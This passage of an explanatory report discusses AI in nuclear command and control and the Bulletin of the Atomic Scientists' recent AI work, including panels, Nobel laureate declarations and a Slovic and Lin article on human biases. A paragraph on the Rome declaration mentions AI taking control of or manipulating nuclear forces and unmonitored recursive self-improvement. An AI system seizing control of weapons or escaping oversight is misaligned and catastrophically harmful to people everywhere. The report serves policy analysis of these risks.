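Shanahan worries most about this kind of route. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many more networks feed or could feed into them. An error in an ordinary intelligence program could travel through several of them, and the leader at the end of the chain might not know AI was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This rule would be more practical than a general promise of human control, because officials could tell whether they had followed it.

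People may also defer to a program even when they know it is wrong. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that users of language models do this, and call it "cognitive surrender". Their finding is not evidence about officers trained to distrust their instruments, but those officers would also have far less time to decide.

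Accurate information can also mislead. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would shorten. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war. When it would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent of a separate group did. When participants saw both strikes side by side, only 5.1 percent chose the larger one, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 percent because the smaller one now looked moderate.

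The experiment did not involve AI, and it surveyed members of the public rather than a president in a crisis. Still, every figure they saw was explicit and none was a trick. A program that chose which options to display could have a similar effect on a leader without making any factual errors.

### The case that AI could help

Ford draws nearly the opposite conclusion about options. A US president facing a warning of attack has minutes to choose from what Ford believes is a limited menu of prepared plans. An AI tool might let the president spare some targets, add others and see the likely civilian deaths, which is hard to do in the time now available. Ford thinks such a tool should be compared with today's system, not with one that gives the president many advisers and days to think. This argument is strong if the president has already decided to respond, but weaker if the question is whether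 to use nuclear weapons at all, because Slovic and Lin's results suggest that a less destructive-looking option makes a strike more likely.

AI could also make alarms more reliable in the false-alarm example. If it cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01 percent, an alarm would be right about half the time instead of 9 percent of the time. But it is hard to know whether that rate would hold in a crisis. Singer notes that there is no training data on nuclear wars, and Chatham House notes that peacetime data differ from crisis data. The benefits are easier to accept when AI is not involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, mentions predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

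Singer thinks the debate focuses on the wrong danger. He found it telling that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. He thinks people will start any nuclear war, but that AI raises the odds by fuelling an arms race, spreading deception and guiding missiles that are harder to detect early. Such missiles could cut decision time from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. He would rather see governments limit those weapons than make symbolic promises about AI.

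Blaming AI can also excuse the people responsible. After an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed more than 150 people in 2026, many critics suspected AI, but *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said people were at fault.

Singer is less convincing when he says that leaders would never blindly follow a machine's advice. Even a self-confident president can depend on a briefing that software filtered several steps earlier. But Bell's interviews since 2025 are closer to Singer's broader view than her Geneva remarks alone would suggest, since she too puts most of the blame on political leaders' choices.

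## What has the Bulletin done about AI since Bell took over?

Since February 2025 the Bulletin has held a panel on AI in nuclear command and control, supported two assemblies of Nobel laureates, published articles on the subject and advertised a fellowship in AI. Bell spoke at the panel and was one of the main organisers of the first assembly. Her connection to the second assembly and the articles is that she runs the Bulletin, which sponsored the assembly and published the articles.

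### The February 2026 panel and the UN resolution

On 19 February 2026, about three weeks after the latest Clock setting, the Bulletin held an online discussion with the Outrider Foundation, an American nonprofit concerned with nuclear weapons and climate change. The event's page, *Decision Time* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), lists Bell first among four speakers but doesn't specify their roles. The others were Paul Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College; Leah Walker, who directs the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab; and Eduardo Sánchez Kiesslich, the Mexican foreign ministry's director-general for the United Nations. Robert K. Elder, Outrider's president and a former chief digital officer of the Bulletin, gave separate remarks. The Bulletin put a recording on YouTube.

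The organisers asked how to build confidence in machine learning in systems that have long relied on human judgement, which guardrails to keep, and where governments might agree. They called AI "a natural consideration" for work that involves so much data. That framing assumes armed forces will want AI in these systems and leaves the panel to discuss how to govern it.

Sánchez Kiesslich had already helped write and present a Mexican-led resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. The resolution mainly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish and carry out policies under which any command system that uses AI "will remain subject to human control and oversight" and never starts a decision to use nuclear weapons by itself. That request appears in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and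 Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech by the director of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group.

General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a majority can pass them over the objections of the states they address. This one also lets those states use AI in nuclear command as long as people oversee it. Even so, Russia and the United States have since published something close to the declaration it requests. Kimball notes that, in reports for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia wrote that human judgement plays "a decisive role", and the United States promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions. The American wording covers the information behind a decision as well as the order itself, as Bell's "red line" did in Geneva under the previous administration. But the nuclear powers have held no sustained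 talks on how to carry out such promises.

### The Chicago assembly

Bell had a much larger part in the July 2025 assembly at the University of Chicago, which brought together about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts. The physics laureates Brian Schmidt and David Gross proposed it after a laureates' declaration in 2024, according to *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) by Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that works to eliminate nuclear weapons. UChicago News' *Nobel laureates, other experts sound alarm* confirms that planning began in 2024, before Bell joined the Bulletin. Pugwash hosted the meeting with the Bulletin, Outrider and the university's Existential Risk Laboratory.

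The Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War lists her as one of ten people on the organising committee. Truthout's *Scientists Say Public Engagement and Pressure Are Key to Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2025) calls her one of the chief organisers and one of six people central to writing the declaration. So she shares responsibility for its text on AI, although she may not have drafted that paragraph.

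*The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) bases its calls for more decision time and for "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" on the fallibility of AI, and the two-person rule on the fallibility of people.

The two-person rule would be the bigger change, at least in the United States, because it would end the president's sole authority. It would offer some protection against a rash leader but less against bad information, since both people might be reading the same briefing from the same software.

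The panels were off the record, but a journalist interviewed about a dozen of the experts for Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* They thought combining AI with nuclear weapons was inevitable and probably already happening. Mallory Stewart, who headed the State Department's arms control bureau when Bell worked there, said cutting AI off entirely would also be a problem. She doubted that governments could regulate AI as they regulate nuclear weapons, because AI's underlying capacity keeps changing while a nuclear weapon's stays much the same.

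By the end of 2025, 129 laureates had signed the declaration. Schmidt told Truthout that it had not yet "changed the dial". Bell told the same reporter that public pressure had come before every major reduction in nuclear danger. None of her quoted remarks were about AI.

### The Castel Gandolfo and Rome assembly

In July 2026 more than 200 people met for two days at Castel Gandolfo, the popes' summer residence, then announced a declaration at Rome's city hall. This time AI was in the assembly's title, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended. The Chicago assembly and International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a doctors' disarmament group, initiated the meeting, according to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026). OSV News' *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a clarion call* names the Bulletin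 among several co-sponsors.

Other people from the Bulletin were more prominent at the event than Bell. Holz, the chair of the Science and Security Board, spoke at the signing. John Mecklin, who edited the Clock statements, moderated the session on AI in nuclear weapon systems, whose panel included Jason Pruet of OpenAI. Neither Clarke nor ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* mentions Bell, so there is no good reason to credit her with the result. Mecklin also co-wrote the Bulletin's news report, *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026), which describes the participants as a group "that could have real impact". The Bulletin co-sponsored the event, so this praise is not independent.

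The Rome signatories asked for much more on AI than the Chicago ones had. Besides the treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for nuclear powers to carry out fail-safe reviews, so that AI cannot take control of their forces or manipulate them. It says developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models break them. It also says nobody should start fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless there is a way to monitor and stop it. Finally, it calls for shared verification and testing that would make a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI possible.

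The Rome text omits the two-person rule and instead calls on states to move away from launch-on-warning, the practice of firing before incoming missiles land. That change would probably do more about false alarms than the two-person rule, because a leader who can wait has time to discover that a warning was wrong, whether it came from software or radar.

The word "reckless" weakens the treaty proposal, because any government can call its own use of AI careful. Kimball, who spoke in Mecklin's session, offered rules that would be easier to test. He would keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from the authority to launch, and would bar AI software from choosing nuclear targets. The second rule would forbid the kind of tool that Ford wants presidents to have for adjusting a strike in a crisis.

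Kimball also had newer evidence than the old Strategic Command remark that the Clock's board reused in January. The head of the command told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse and interpret huge amounts of data.

Some of the dangers Kimball described would remain even if every government kept its promise of human control. AI may become good at finding and tracking another country's missiles, submarines and bombers. A government that feared losing its ability to retaliate might then build more weapons, or strike first in a crisis. People would make those choices, and their own command system might not use AI at all.

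Supporters of the declaration disagree about what governments should do. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs the physicians' group, told the Peace and Health Blog that nobody can reverse the integration of AI, so governments must eliminate nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* objects that nuclear weapons and AI need different instruments. Governments can count and destroy warheads, but AI is a general-purpose technology already present in intelligence analysis and military planning. Anyone drafting the treaty would have to define nuclear command, and much of the software that matters may fall just outside that definition.

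### Slovic and Lin's argument

The Bulletin's most developed recent argument about AI and nuclear war is in the October 2026 article by Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin, who are not on its staff. Bell's only connection to the article is that she heads the publisher.

Slovic and Lin begin with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that people in the industry believe superintelligence could kill everyone within the decade. They then discuss the ordinary human weaknesses that AI could make worse.

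One such weakness is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. Slovic and Lin use it to explain why the Iran survey found nearly equal support for the smaller and larger strikes. They conclude that more accurate AI alone cannot solve this problem, because a leader can read a correct casualty estimate and still fail to grasp what it means.

People also have limited attention. In a crisis, the vivid and legitimate goal of saving troops or stopping an attack can crowd out everything else. Ruined harvests, mass starvation and the collapse of health care are much harder to picture, though they could kill far more people. A program that reported mainly on the battlefield would reinforce this imbalance, even if everything it reported were true.

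Which options are presented can also distort judgement. The smaller strike appealed to participants once they saw it beside the larger one, which Slovic and Lin call a "better nuclear bomb" mindset. They connect it to a Pentagon review meant to give the president more nuclear options, which they fear will make nuclear use more likely. AI could produce longer lists of options faster, though this distortion can occur even when AI doesn't produce the list.

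AI's more distinctive contribution is speed and volume. Warnings, images and interpretations can arrive faster than anyone can digest them, and some will be false or ambiguous. Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and an uncertain, worried official thinks the other side may be preparing. If the official responds by putting forces on alert, the other side's sensors may detect that just as accurately, and each government will have real evidence that its rival is preparing.

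The survey supports the claims about numbing and comparison, but the claims about speed and overload rest on reasoning and on cases such as the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. No experiment they describe shows that AI makes the numbing worse. But the institutions they want, which would protect leaders from their own worst impulses, would be worth having even if AI added little to the danger.

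### Earlier coverage and the new fellowship

The Bulletin was publishing on this subject well before Bell arrived. In October 2022, it ran an op-ed for the anniversary of the Cuban Missile Crisis in which the writer warned that AI, "if thoughtlessly deployed", could increase the risk of accidents and miscalculation. In a post about the op-ed, *Sixty years after the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the writer recalled being asked to keep it mostly about nuclear issues, with only a little on AI. In July 2023, the Bulletin published *Artificial escalation*, about the future of nuclear risk. Slovic and Lin link to it when they mention fears of AI escaping human control.

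The February panel is the clearest example of AI work that the Bulletin itself started under Bell, because the Chicago assembly was planned in 2024 and others started the one in Rome.

In August 2026 the Bulletin invited applications for editorial fellowships in two fields, biosecurity and "disruptive technology/AI". The editor-in-chief chooses the fellows in consultation with Bell, as chief executive, and with the editorial staff, according to *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026).

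The public evidence of funding relates more to events than to journalism. Outrider was a partner in both the panel and the Chicago assembly, and the assembly's website carries the logo of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation. Neither connection shows how much the Bulletin spends on covering AI.
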